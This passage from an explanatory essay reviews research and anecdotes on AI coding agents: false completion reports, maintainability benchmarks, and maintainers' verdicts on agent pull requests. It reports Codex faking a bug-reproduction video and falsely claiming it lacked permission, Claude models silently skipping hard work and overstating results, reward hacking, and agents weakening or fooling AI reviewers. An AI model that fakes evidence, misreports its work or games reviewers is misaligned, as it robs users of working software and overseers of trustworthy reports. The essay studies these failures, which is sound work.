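Luu describes a more elaborate case from 2025. He asked OpenAI's Codex to find which change to a program, within a given range of dates, had introduced a bug in its user interface. Codex first named a change from outside that range, then one or two that were obviously wrong, and finally a plausible one. When Luu asked for proof, Codex said it had written a test that confirmed its answer. Luu then asked for a video of the bug in the normal test environment. Codex falsely said it lacked permission and offered a video from a different browser setup. The video showed the feature working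 before the change and failing after it.

Luu tried both versions by hand and found that the demonstration was fabricated. Codex had built an artificial browser environment that produced the expected pictures. It may have lacked the skill to find the real cause, but making a convincing fake also takes skill. Each request for proof gave it something new to satisfy, and it eventually satisfied the request for a video without finding the bug.

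### Greenblatt's case for apparent success

Ryan Greenblatt offers a general explanation for such behaviour in *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (Redwood Research, April 2026). He argues that models seek apparent success, meaning they tend to make their work look good, sometimes at the expense of doing it well. His evidence comes mostly from his own use of Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, often on long, hard tasks without supervision. He expects the problem to be much rarer in ordinary programming where a user is closely involved.

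In one case, Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to asynchronous code, which can do other work while it waits for something, and to make it possible to interrupt the program at several points. The model wrote asynchronous versions of most functions, but the program kept using the old ones. The model added no way to interrupt the program and ran no tests. The existing tests passed because the code they ran hadn't changed. In its report, the model wrote that it had kept the old versions for "backward compatibility". When Greenblatt asked whether it had converted the program, it said that it hadn't.

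He saw this repeatedly. When a set-up script for new computers printed errors, the model reported that the job was done, but acknowledged the errors when he asked later. Opus 4.5 also regularly left out parts of large, loosely specified tasks and then claimed to have finished. If he asked whether it had completed the full instructions, it typically admitted at once that it hadn't. It tended to leave out the harder parts, where it isn't easy to check whether the work has been done. He also found that the models tended to write narrow tests that were likely to pass rather than test whole programs.

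Greenblatt thinks the main cause is how companies grade hard-to-check work in training. Automatic tests have loopholes, but for this work the grader may have no reliable test. He guesses that training rewarded models for leaving out parts where they might clearly fail and not mentioning it. Suppose work gets a reward of 1 if it looks complete and 0 if it has a visible fault. A model that attempts a difficult part gets it right 70 per cent of the time and otherwise leaves a visible fault, so its average reward is 0.7. If it skips that part without saying so, the grader notices only 10 per cent of the time, so its average reward is 0.9. Training then makes the model more likely to skip such parts without saying so, even though it could usually have done them correctly.

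This would explain why models skip the hard parts, but Greenblatt didn't observe the training and calls his account speculative. He attributes most of the behaviour to a jumble of habits that scored well in training, and doesn't think the models are secretly planning anything.

### Is this misalignment or a lack of skill?

An employee of an AI company, who sometimes calls current models "pretty aligned", replied in the comments that the post left out some good news. The employee didn't dispute particular observations, but said that current models don't scheme against their developers or seek power, and that they generally admit their mistakes when asked directly. Greenblatt agreed about the admissions but was less sure that models never deliberately cover up mistakes. They disagree about how serious the problem is. A model can work towards apparent success without scheming, so the reply doesn't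 count against the view that agents write bad code because they aim at the wrong goal.

Another commenter thought many of the examples lie on the border between alignment and capability. Greenblatt accepts that he can't tell which is involved in many of them. He suspects that models quietly replace a hard requirement with an easier one partly because they don't fully understand the task and partly because they don't check whether the easier version is useful.

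The admissions are Greenblatt's best evidence that the models had the information all along. But a question such as "did you complete the full instructions?" may prompt the model to compare its work with the request for the first time, and only then discover the gap. Greenblatt himself noticed that asking a model to look for issues can make it assume there is one. An experimenter could ask the same question after 100 finished jobs and 100 unfinished ones. If the model admitted omissions in 95 of the unfinished jobs and 5 of the finished ones, it could tell them apart, but if it did so in 95 of each, its admissions wouldn't show whether a job was finished.

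A model that passed this test might have noticed the omission only when asked. It would still have failed to do something it could easily have done, because comparing the work with the request takes one extra step. Whether that step counts as part of an engineer's skill is the question about terminology from earlier.

### Half a year into the forecast

Greenblatt gave about a 70 per cent chance that within a year this behaviour would be greatly reduced, or at least no longer be one of the main obstacles to using the models. He gave about a 45 per cent chance that it would be almost completely gone. Both estimates are for tasks as hard for the new models as his tasks were for Opus 4.5 and 4.6, and about as difficult to check. He was confident that models would stop quitting early for no good reason, but less sure that they would stop overselling their work. He expected the problem to persist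 in work whose quality even experts disagree about.

In its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a document about the model's abilities and safety, Anthropic called it the best-aligned model it had released. Greenblatt was sceptical because the cards for Opus 4.5 and 4.6 had also been favourable. According to the Mythos Preview card, the model still reward-hacked on about 20 per cent of impossible tasks when clearly told not to, much like earlier models. A commenter on Greenblatt's post said that Anthropic's announcement of Opus 4.7 also claimed improvements in many of the behaviours the post described.

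Results from outside Anthropic suggest some improvement too. In the experiment by Cuadron and Gupta, Claude Opus 4.8, released in May, submitted work with a new fault as complete in 12.6 per cent of requests, compared with 4.2 per cent for Opus 5.5, released in September. OpenAI's models improved less, from 10.1 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 8.4 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. But these figures may reflect more skill rather than more accurate reporting, because even an agent that calls every job finished gives fewer false reports if it programs better. In FeatureArc, Opus 5.5 scored best, but when it had failed the previous stage, it overlooked the earlier error in 95.2 per cent of cases, about the same as the average agent.

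GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI shelved in September, was less lazy than its predecessor but more deceptive. This is only one model, but the result fits Greenblatt's forecast, which is more confident about early stopping than about overselling. The forecast runs until April 2027, and none of these tests used tasks quite like his.

### What a second model catches

If agents can't judge their own work reliably, a user could have another model review it, but in Cuadron and Gupta's test, model reviewers were right 53 per cent of the time on average. Each of the ten models judged 2,180 finished programs without being told who had written them. Half the programs were wrong, and each wrong program had a correct counterpart by the same author for the same request.

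A reviewer can look useful simply because it accepts nearly everything or rejects a lot. The researchers therefore used a measure called Youden's *J*:

*J* = share of wrong programs rejected − share of correct programs rejected

A perfect reviewer scores 1, and one that accepts everything or guesses at random scores 0. The best of the ten models scored 0.15. The Claude models, both GLM models and Kimi K3 accepted 77 to 95 per cent of the wrong programs. The three GPT models were stricter, but they rejected 41 to 58 per cent of the correct programs.

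These programs were a hard test for a reviewer because an agent had already submitted every wrong one as finished, usually after running tests, so most of the obvious bugs would have been gone. A reviewer should do better on rough drafts and on faults that are easier to recognise than subtle logic errors. For example, the AI reviewer in Vaid's experiment caught nearly every cheat.

Greenblatt also finds that reviewers often point out when a report greatly oversells the work, and that they usually find cheating if he tells them what kind to look for. But a persuasive report sometimes convinces them that the agent achieved something it hadn't, occasionally even when he had described the exact kind of cheating in advance. Agents that start their own reviewers sometimes instruct them in ways that make the review less critical. Runs in which the agent cheats can also look better to a reviewer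 than runs in which it doesn't, so choosing the best-reviewed run may mean choosing a worse program. Greenblatt resolved about 80 per cent of one aspect of the problem and about 50 per cent of another by using reviewers and instructions he had tailored to it.

Luu has had better results with narrower questions. When an agent claims to have reproduced a bug, he has other agents check the claim independently and repeatedly, which removes many false claims. Giving the agents different roles, including contrarian, also helps, as does having one examine the video while another reads the code that produced it. An agent that read the code behind Codex's video would have had a good chance of noticing that the browser environment was artificial.

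## Why agents' code becomes harder to change

An agent can test its work carefully, report it accurately and still leave a program that is hard to change. How hard it is to change depends a lot on the program's *architecture*, meaning what each part does and which other parts it relies on.

Suppose the tennis club's program has to check in four places whether a member may vote: when it prints ballots, opens the online vote, counts the votes and works out the majority. In one version, all four places call one function, `can_vote(member)`. In another, each place has its own copy of the rule `member["age"] >= 18`. Both versions give the same results for every input, so they pass or fail the same tests of what the program does today.

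Then the club lowers the voting age to 16. The first version needs one edit and the second needs four. If a programmer finds and corrects each copy with probability 0.9, the chance of getting all four right is 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. If the programmer missed the copy in the vote-counting code, the program would send ballots to 16-year-olds and then discard their votes.

### A function for every number type

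*Needle in the Repo* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 21 small C++ projects for detecting faults of this kind. The researchers tested 23 configurations of GPT, Claude, Gemini and Qwen models on it. Eleven were agents, and the other twelve were models without an agent's tools.

One project has a function that adds two numbers. In three steps, the model has to make it work for ordinary whole numbers, then for two kinds of decimal number, and finally for very large whole numbers. There are two obvious ways to do this:

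```cpp
// A definition for each type (two of the four shown)
int    add(int a, int b)       { return a + b; }
double add(double a, double b) { return a + b; }

// One definition for every type
template <typename T>
T add(T a, T b) { return a + b; }
```

Seventeen of the 23 configurations wrote a separate definition for each type, passed every test and failed a hidden check of the code's structure. (A table in the same paper puts the count at 13, not 17.) The check looks for a general definition and allows at most one definition for a particular type. A general definition handles a fifth type of number without new code.

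This is a mild fault. Four one-line functions are easy to maintain, and they avoid a problem with the general version, which also accepts text and would join "4" and "2" into "42". The example shows how a program can pass every test and still fail on structure, but it doesn't show that the 17 configurations wrote code that is hard to change.

### Who decides what good structure is

In this benchmark, the researchers started from established design principles, such as keeping separate jobs in separate parts, and chose nine things that can go wrong when somebody changes a program. For each project, they wrote a request that doesn't mention structure and starter code that allows both a good solution and a shortcut. Then they wrote the hidden check and adjusted it until it could separate good solutions from shortcuts and near misses.

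Another project can already filter a list of records, and it checks in one place that each filter is valid. The agent is asked to make it accept filters typed as text, such as `status=open, priority=3`. A good solution converts the text into the form the program already uses and lets the existing code check it. The shortcut is to write a second checker for typed filters, which somebody would also have to update whenever the rules for priorities change. None of the 23 configurations passed this task.

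Most engineers would probably agree with the researchers about the filters, though fewer might agree about `add`. Some of the checks are also crude. The filter check includes a search for two standard C++ functions that deal with digits, and another project's check looks for a new type whose name fits the project's conventions. Such checks could reject a sensible program or accept a badly arranged one.

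The average configuration passed 36.2 per cent of the tasks, and the best passed 57.1 per cent. Structural faults alone explain only some of the failures. Of the 483 attempts, 175 passed both the tests and the structural check, and 64 passed the tests but failed the check. So about one working program in four had a structural fault, but most of the failed attempts behaved wrongly or didn't compile. Those failures were probably more common than they would be in normal use, because the agents could read the projects but not run anything.

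Configurations passed 53.5 per cent of single-change tasks but only 20.6 per cent of multi-step tasks, where each step builds on the code from the one before.

### Extending the same program again and again

In *SlopCodeBench*, Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at what happens when agents keep building on their own code. An agent starts with an empty folder and writes a program to a specification. It then gets a new specification that extends the program, and this repeats for three to eight rounds. Each round is a new conversation, so the code is all the agent has from earlier rounds. The 36 problems have 196 rounds in total, and hidden tests check the program after each round.

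In one problem, the agent writes a tool that searches source code. The first version handles only Python. The second round adds JavaScript and C++, the third adds searches by code structure, the fourth adds automatic corrections, and the fifth adds three more languages. An agent that writes Python's rules into every part of the tool has a lot to rewrite in the second round and again in the fifth.

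The researchers measured two kinds of decay. *Verbosity* is the share of lines that duplicate other code or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code. *Structural erosion* measures how much of a program's complexity sits in a few complicated functions. Each function gets a mass:

mass = complexity × √(lines of code)

Complexity here is the number of independent paths through the function, which grows with every "if" and every loop. Then

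erosion = mass of functions with complexity above 10 / mass of all functions

Suppose a program has one function with complexity 16 and 100 lines, and ten functions with complexity 2 and 16 lines each. The large function has a mass of 16 × √100 = 160, and the small ones have a mass of 2 × √16 = 8 each, or 80 in total. Erosion is 160/240, or about 0.67. If a programmer splits the large function into pieces with a complexity of 10 or less, erosion falls to zero, whether or not the split makes sense.

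Erosion rose as the work went on in 77 per cent of cases, and verbosity in 75.5 per cent. In one program written by Claude Opus 4.7, the main function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight rounds. The agent first used a standard tool to read command-line options, but later replaced it with a loop that gave each of seven options its own nearly identical pair of branches.

None of the 15 models solved a whole problem. The best, GPT-5.5, passed all the tests in 14.8 per cent of rounds. That figure is low partly because the tests for each round include those for all earlier rounds, so an early mistake can make every later round fail. When the researchers counted only the tests for the new work, GPT-5.5 passed 28.1 per cent.

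They also measured 473 Python projects from GitHub. Average erosion was 0.68 in agents' programs and 0.34 in the GitHub projects, while average verbosity was 0.44 and 0.19. Erosion increased over time in 53 per cent of the GitHub projects, so human code erodes too, but less often than agents' code.

This comparison is somewhat unfair to the agents. The researchers designed the 137 patterns to detect the kinds of wasteful code that agents are known to write, and wasteful code written by humans may look different. Human programmers also weren't given the same 36 problems. The GitHub projects had different purposes, and a round in the benchmark isn't the same size as a step between two saved versions of a real project.

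### The same change to human and agent code

High erosion doesn't prove that the next change will fail. Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, tested that by having an agent make the same change to two versions of a program. Their method, CodeThread, works like this:

1. The researchers take a real project as it was before a known change, and remove the contents of the functions involved.
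2. An agent writes the missing code. The researchers keep its version only if it passes the existing tests and still fails the tests for the later change.
3. The same model then makes the later change twice, once on the agent's version and once on the developers' original.

The table shows how much the success rate changed, in percentage points, when the model worked on agent code instead of human code.

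| Model | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Multilingual | SWE-bench Pro | FeatBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −5.1 | −3.1 | −7.7 | +6.2 |
| GPT-5 | −1.0 | +3.1 | +0.8 | −12.5 |
| GLM 4.7 | −3.0 | −3.1 | −13.1 | −6.2 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | −6.1 | −3.1 | −6.9 | 0.0 |

Twelve of the 16 figures are negative. The FeatBench column covers only 16 tasks, so Claude's gain of 6.2 points comes from a single task. The SWE-bench Pro column deserves the most weight because it covers about 260 tasks. On those tasks, three of the four models did about 7 to 13 points worse on agent code. The researchers ran each task only once per version, so some of the differences are due to chance.

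They then looked at the tasks where only one version led to success. The usual measures of the complexity and length of the code the agent had filled in didn't predict which version it was. A better predictor was whether the agent had changed which inputs a function accepts or how it handles errors. When the agent had changed either, the odds that only the human version led to success were 1.83 times as high.

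In the club's program, the developers' function might read `member["address"]`, which raises an error for a member without an address. An agent might write `member.get("address", "")`, which returns empty text instead. If no test includes such a member, both versions pass. When the secretary later asks for a list of members with missing addresses, the next agent writes code to list every member whose lookup raises an error. With the first agent's version, no lookup does, so the list is empty even when addresses are missing.

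This kind of fault is closer to a hidden bug than to bad architecture, because the two functions do different things and the tests didn't cover the difference. It explains only part of the gap. Patel and colleagues used a language model to trace the failures and linked 20.6 per cent of them to changed input or error handling. They don't know the cause of 74.4 per cent.

### Bad structure or old bugs?

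An agent's code can make the next change harder because it is badly organized or because it is already broken. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes these two causes. The study used 100 sequences of three real changes from 50 Python projects. Agents made the second and third changes twice, once on top of the developers' earlier changes and once on top of their own. The study compared 1,996 of these pairs of attempts across five coding systems, each run with GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash.

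On their own code, agents completed 5.6 percentage points fewer of the new tasks. When the tests for all earlier changes also had to pass, the gap was 14 points. The researchers divided the pairs by whether the agent's own code failed earlier tests before the new task began. The table shows the percentage of tasks after which all old and new tests passed.

| State of the agent's earlier code | Pairs | Working on developers' code | Working on its own code |
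|---|---|---|---|
| Already fails earlier tests | 1,349 | 23.7 | 1.9 |
| Passes all earlier tests | 647 | 54.3 | 56.6 |

The first row accounts for the whole gap. Agents lost 21.9 points on 1,349 pairs (the rounded figures in the table give 21.8) and gained 2.3 points on 647, and the weighted average is

(1,349 × −21.9 + 647 × 2.3) / 1,996 ≈ −14

Part of that loss is automatic, because a program that starts with a failing test can't count as a success until the agent repairs it. But agents also completed the new task itself 7.6 percentage points less often when they started from their own broken code.

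In one project, which reads lists of changes to files, an agent had to add a function that accepts such a list as text. It split the text into lines in a way that removed the line endings, and failed the hidden tests. For the next task, it copied this faulty method into another part of the program and failed again. When the same agent started from the developers' code, it used their method and passed. Codex similarly wrote more bugs after buggy examples, and it too could write correct code when the surrounding code was correct.

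When the inherited code had passed its earlier tests, agents did about as well building on their own code as on the developers'. After removing tasks that the earlier changes had already solved, Pan and colleagues found a difference of 2.7 points in favour of the agents' code (95 per cent confidence interval −0.5 to 6.1). Cuadron and Gupta also found little difference when agents built on correct agent code.

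Still, in one of Pan and colleagues' cases, code passed its tests and caused trouble later. An agent had to update parse_crontab, a library that reads schedules for recurring jobs, for Python 3, which no longer has some names the library used. The developers had defined the missing names once for the whole file. The agent changed only the places in one function where the task needed those names. Both versions passed the tests for this task and the next. But code that the developers added later relied on the names being defined. When the agent then had to let a range of weekdays end in "sun", eight of ten tests failed in a part of the program that has nothing to do with weekdays.

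The case is a little unfair to the agent, because the developers wrote the later code for their own version. Someone adding that code to the agent's version would have seen the error immediately. The case is also not typical. Among the 647 pairs where the inherited code passed its tests, the developers' version alone led to success in 38 and the agent's version alone in 53.

### Why the experiments disagree

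CodeThread also used only agent code that passed the existing tests, yet Patel and colleagues found a gap where Pan and colleagues found none. The models in CodeThread were older, and many of its tasks came from larger projects. Its existing tests may also have missed more of what the original functions did, which would fit the link with input and error handling.

The difference from SlopCodeBench may come from who designed the program. In Pan and colleagues' study, the typical project had about 1,700 lines and the typical change affected 17, so nearly all of the architecture was still the developers' work. In SlopCodeBench, the agent designs the whole program and then extends it up to seven times. Agents may therefore be able to make sound small changes to a well-built program without being able to build one that stays easy to change. SlopCodeBench can't confirm this, because its later rounds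 may be harder and no agent was given a well-built program to start them from.

All three experiments also measure how hard the code is for another agent to change. An agent can read 500 lines of repetitive code in seconds, while a person may lose patience or miss the one branch that differs.

### What happens in live projects

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025) compares open-source projects that adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in coding agent, with similar projects that didn't. Adopting Cursor raised the complexity of the code by about 9 per cent and multiplied the number of lines added by 1.84. The study also finds that complexity slows later work, but estimates that complexity would have to roughly triple to cancel the gain in speed, far more than the 9 per cent increase. However, lines added are a poor measure of progress if the code is bloated, because an agent that writes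 200 lines where eight would do looks 25 times as productive.

Other researchers have measured how long agents' code survives before somebody changes it, and they disagree. One group found that lines written by humans last longer than lines written by any agent it studied. Another found that human and agent code survive at similar rates, but that agents' code has more bug fixes. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, tested how much such results depend on the method. They followed 854,139 lines from 2,802 accepted pull requests (proposed changes to a code base) in 215 projects and analysed them in 88 ways, varying, for example, whether they counted lines or whole pull requests and whether renaming a variable counted as a change.

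Nearly every method found that code from agents that a developer supervises, mostly GitHub Copilot, survives longer than human code, or at least as long. For Devin, which works largely by itself, the result depended on the method. When the researchers treated every line as independent, 15 of 22 analyses that compared code across projects found that people changed Devin's code sooner than human code. But lines aren't independent, because a single decision to reformat a file can change 1,000 of them. When the researchers accounted for this by grouping the lines by project, only 3 of the 22 analyses still found a difference, which is no more than chance would produce.

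Long survival isn't necessarily a good sign either. A line may last because it works well, because nobody uses that part of the program, or because the code around it is so tangled that people are afraid to change it. We can therefore learn little from these figures about whether agents' code is hard to change, though they are evidence against the claim that people soon have to rewrite most of it.

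### Sound design and weak logic?

Staron (2026), a professor of software engineering, titled a blog post *Junior Architects with Shaky Logic*, which suggests the opposite problem, that models design programs well but get the details wrong. The post reviews *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?* (Chong, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), but neither the review nor the experiment it describes gives evidence of good design.

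Chong and colleagues asked three models to make 212 small changes across eight projects written in C. Each change affected a single function, and a typical bug fix was four lines long, so the models had hardly any architectural decisions to make. They had one attempt at each change and couldn't run their code. Their success rate ranged from 0 to 60 per cent, depending on the project.

Some of the failures do look like weak logic. In one case, GPT-4o was told that a function returned the wrong element and that the right one was at index `p`. It changed the calculation of `p`, which was already correct, and used a variable that doesn't exist. The request left almost nothing open, so this is good evidence that GPT-4o lacked skill at this task. But it is an old model without tools, so the result may not hold for today's agents.

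### Does asking for better structure help?

Agents may write badly structured code because training doesn't reward good structure. A reward based only on tests is the same for the program with `can_vote` and the one with four copies of the age rule. The four copies would lower the model's reward only if training later required the model to change the voting age and scored the result. Some companies may already train models this way.

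If the missing reward were the only cause, a model should write better code when asked to. Orlanski and colleagues tested this by giving the agent a list of common kinds of bloated and overcomplicated code to avoid.

| Model | Erosion: plain request | Erosion: with instructions | Verbosity: plain request | Verbosity: with instructions | Rounds passed (%): plain request | Rounds passed (%): with instructions |
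|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.31 | 11.2 | 11.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.51 | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.24 | 10.7 | 9.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.32 | 0.21 | 14.8 | 9.2 |

With the instructions, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 wrote programs with less erosion than the average GitHub project (0.34). This supports the view that agents aim at the wrong goal, because the same models could write much tidier code than they normally did. However, the instructions told the models what to avoid, and the researchers' measures count some of the same things.

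But the tidier programs still decayed, mostly at about the same rate as before. Only GPT-5.4's code improved between the first round and the last. The programs didn't pass more tests either, and GPT-5.5's passed fewer. That drop may be exaggerated, since the figures for plain requests come from each model's best run. Telling agents to write a plan first had similar effects. So the models can produce code that looks better, but there is no sign that they found that code easier to extend.

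A second explanation, that an agent can't keep enough of the program in view, is plausible for very large projects but doesn't fit the failures described here well. The projects in *Needle in the Repo* are small, and the seven pairs of nearly identical branches that Opus 4.7 wrote were all in one 240-line function. Starting a new conversation for each round may matter more than the size of the project, because the agent loses its reasons for earlier decisions. Naur made the same complaint about programs whose original team has left.

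The third possibility is that models lack design judgement, which would be a missing skill. In *Needle in the Repo*, they did worst on tasks that require keeping parts of a program independent of one another, passing 2 of 46 attempts. But the models hadn't been asked for good structure, so these results don't show whether they lacked judgement or aimed at the wrong goal. The continuing decay in SlopCodeBench is better evidence of poor judgement, because those agents had been told what to avoid.

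Design judgement is also hard to assess fairly, because it involves guessing what will change. In the first round of the code-search problem, the agent can't know that five more languages will follow. If it prepares for them and they never come, it has written needless code, which is also sloppy. A good programmer might well write the first version for Python alone and reorganise it when the second language arrives. Agents seem to be worse at reorganising. A test would be to have an agent reorganise its program between rounds, without adding features, and check whether the next round goes better than it does without that step.

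The programmer who complained online that Opus 4.6 dismisses newly failing tests as "pre-existing" also says that the model often identifies the right solution to an architectural problem, rejects it as too large or time-consuming, and patches the symptom instead. When the programmer makes it undo the patch, it carries out the proper solution, usually in less time than the patch took. This is one person's recollection, but if it is accurate, the model had both the judgement and the skill, and its behaviour worked towards something else, such as finishing quickly. The same programmer also says that Opus 4.6 has never managed to move a whole program over to a new version of a function used in more than about 100 places, and has never admitted leaving the job unfinished.

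## What maintainers and users find in agents' code

In open-source projects, a maintainer decides whether to merge an agent's pull request and has to deal with the code afterwards. In March 2026, METR published a study comparing maintainers' decisions with the automatic scores on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark whose tests have faults. METR hired four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects, scikit-learn (machine learning), Sphinx (documentation) and pytest (testing). They reviewed 296 pull requests by five models without being told whether a model or a human had written the code.

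The agents had attempted each of 95 issues once. The maintainers reviewed the results on GitHub as they normally would, except that they couldn't run the project's automatic checks. METR also asked them to overlook missing tests, because nobody had told the agents to write any.

Of the pull requests the maintainers reviewed, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. METR counted patches that failed the tests as rejected. To check this assumption, it showed the maintainers 31 failing patches for 27 issues, and found only one issue where a valid patch had failed the tests. OpenAI's audit suggests that valid patches fail more often than this, at least on hard problems.

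The maintainers also reviewed 47 patches that humans had written and the projects had really merged. They would have merged only 68 per cent of these, so METR uses that figure as the standard for agents:

adjusted merge rate = agent's merge rate / 0.68

An agent whose patches the maintainers would merge 34 per cent of the time therefore has an adjusted merge rate of 50 per cent. On average, the adjusted merge rate was 24 percentage points below the test score. About 56 per cent of attempts passed the tests, so the maintainers would have rejected about 43 per cent (24/56) of the passing patches, which METR calls roughly half. Without the adjustment, the gap is 35 points and the share of passing patches rejected is about 63 per cent.

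The adjustment assumes that maintainers are as fussy about good agent patches as about good human ones. Many of their objections to the human patches seem to have been minor, since they judged the average human patch to be 90 per cent of the way to being mergeable. METR therefore also tried a milder standard, counting a patch as a success if it was more than 80 per cent of the way there. The agents still scored only about half as high as on the tests. The gap ranged from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest, so four other maintainers might have produced a rather different average.

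### Why the maintainers said no

METR sorted most of the rejections of passing patches into three kinds. In one kind, the core function was wrong: the patch had bugs or didn't fix the reported problem. The tennis club's mailing list function has a fault of this kind. The agents couldn't see the benchmark's tests, so they can't have tailored their code to them. A misunderstanding or an ordinary bug is therefore more likely, which favours the inability view. But an agent can also aim at a check of its own, such as making the example in the bug report work, so the agents may have aimed at the wrong goal in some of these patches.

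Other patches fixed the problem but broke other code. This also favours the inability view, because breaking working code doesn't help an agent pass a test. More likely, the agent didn't foresee how its change would affect the rest of the code.

The third kind is poor code quality, such as code that is too long or ignores the project's standards. The wrong-target view explains this better, because the standards are usually visible in the surrounding code but tests don't score them. In SlopCodeBench, newer GPT models wrote much tidier code when instructed to. METR thinks better prompting would probably solve many of the quality problems in its study, but it didn't try this.

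The mix of reasons patches failed changed from model to model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed far more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more patches whose core function was wrong. With Claude Opus 4, many attempts that would earlier have failed the tests passed them and had only quality problems, so the merge rate hardly rose. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mostly in quality. GPT-5 was much weaker on quality than the Claude models.

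METR also calculated each model's 50 per cent time horizon twice, once from the tests and once from the maintainers' decisions.

| Model | Patches that passed the tests | Horizon according to the tests | Horizon according to maintainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
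| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

GPT-5 passed the tests about as often as the best Claude models, but its time horizon by the maintainers' standard was no longer than that of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the oldest model in the study. So a model can get much better at passing tests without getting much better at writing code that maintainers would accept. These horizons are rough estimates, because METR had to extrapolate from tasks that don't vary much in length.

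METR doesn't claim that the agents were incapable of writing mergeable code. The agents had one attempt and couldn't respond to review, whereas human developers normally revise their work after comments. The models also date from mid-2024 to September 2025, before the jump that many programmers noticed that November. In The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, Joel Becker, one of the researchers, says capabilities are growing fast enough to close even large gaps quickly. METR's own data are weak evidence that the gap is growing instead, since merge rates rose about 10 points a year more slowly than test scores. But the difference shrinks to 4 points, with a very wide margin of error, when counting only models that were the best available at release. Nobody seems to have repeated the study with models from 2026.

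### An earlier test on longer jobs

METR's *Research Update* (August 2025) describes a smaller, earlier study in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet worked on 18 issues from two large open-source projects, stdlib and Hypothesis. The issues were bigger than those in the later study. The human solutions changed more than 500 lines on average, compared with 17 there, and had taken their developers 1.3 hours.

The agent passed the human developers' tests in 38 per cent of its attempts. METR staff, not the projects' maintainers, reviewed 15 of its pull requests and judged none ready to merge. Four of the 15 had passed the developers' tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own. Three of them had poor documentation, three had formatting or similar errors, two had other quality problems, and one got the core function wrong. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make these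 four ready, about a third of the time a human had taken to do the whole job.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet could write documentation, and METR says that telling an agent it forgot the documentation might be enough to fix that fault. This supports the view that agents aim at the wrong goal. But all 15 pull requests had at least three kinds of problem, and the agent never dealt with all of them in a single attempt. It may have lacked the skill of keeping track of many requirements at once. The two projects have unusually strict standards, so code with the same faults might be acceptable elsewhere.

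### What a merge leaves unchecked

A maintainer's approval doesn't prove that the code works as promised. In *Merged, Not Measured*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) found 1,262 performance fixes among 71,677 pull requests by six agents. These fixes are meant to make a program run faster or use less memory. People had merged 57 per cent of the fixes that were no longer open.

The researchers then tested 30 merged fixes:

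1. They built the program as it was before the fix and as it was after.
2. They ran the same operation on both versions with small, medium and large inputs, 12 times for each size.
3. They counted a fix as delivering its gain if it cut the cost on the large input by at least 5 per cent, by more than chance would explain, and matched any figure the agent had claimed.

Eighteen fixes delivered. Three helped less than the agent had claimed, six made no significant difference, and three made the program slower.

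Qi and colleagues also generated tests for the changed lines and compared the two versions' results. In 14 of the 30 fixes, the program's behaviour changed in a way the description didn't mention. In ten of those, the new version failed or gave a different result on inputs the function was supposed to handle. For example, one agent switched from checking every key in turn to using a binary search, which repeatedly halves an ordered list. With 600 keys, the new search was 4.8 times as fast, but it could miss a key when keys had been added in descending order. After another fix, a program that limits how often each client may send requests let a blocked client through when more than 1,024 clients were active.

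The tests that came with the fixes offered little protection. The researchers could run them on the old code in 28 cases, and in 17 of those the tests passed even without the fix. One agent's speed test, for a different fix, allowed a function 100 milliseconds to process 100 file paths. The old code needed about 0.04 milliseconds, so the function could have become 2,000 times slower and still passed.

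In a fix to wavesurfer.js, which displays sound as a picture, Codex was supposed to store some results so that the program needn't recalculate them whenever the user zooms. The new code checks a field to see whether the stored results are still valid, but nothing fills in that field, so the program recalculates everything each time. The project's owner merged the fix after four minutes without a comment. The SQLite rewrite had a similar fault, a flag that the program set but the planner never read. The wavesurfer.js fix has only 19 lines, so program size can't fully explain such faults. This is good evidence for the inability view, though an agent that cared about speed could have timed one zoom and noticed that nothing had changed.

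Most of the other faults don't clearly favour either view. If an agent's binary search fails on unordered keys, the agent may not have foreseen the problem, or it may have aimed for a convincing claim of speed and left the rest unchecked. The 30 fixes also aren't a random sample, because the researchers chose ones they could build and time easily. That favoured small changes, so the share that didn't work as claimed may be lower among merged fixes in general.

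*Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) followed a larger group of 6,774 merged agent pull requests. The odds that one needed a later fix were 1.62 times those for human pull requests in the same projects. If 10 per cent of human merges needed a fix, for example, about 15 per cent of agent merges would. The merges that later needed a fix differed from the others in few ways that a reviewer could have seen at the time.

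### Why projects turn agents' work away

A rejection is also hard to interpret. Qi and colleagues describe a pull request to the crewAI project in which the agent Devin deleted two lines that recorded the same result twice. A maintainer's account posted a review written by AI agents, nobody approved the change, and Devin closed the pull request for inactivity after eight days. Four weeks later, a human developer proposed deleting the same two lines, and the project merged the change within 14 minutes.

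A project's past merge rate for agent pull requests was also a better predictor of whether it would merge a performance fix than anything the researchers measured about the fix itself. Projects that had merged at most 40 per cent of earlier agent pull requests merged 33 per cent of the performance fixes, while those that had merged more than 90 per cent merged 84 per cent.

Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, read through 353 rejected pull requests by five agents. They sorted them like this:

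| Reason for rejection | Pull requests | Share |
|---|---|---|
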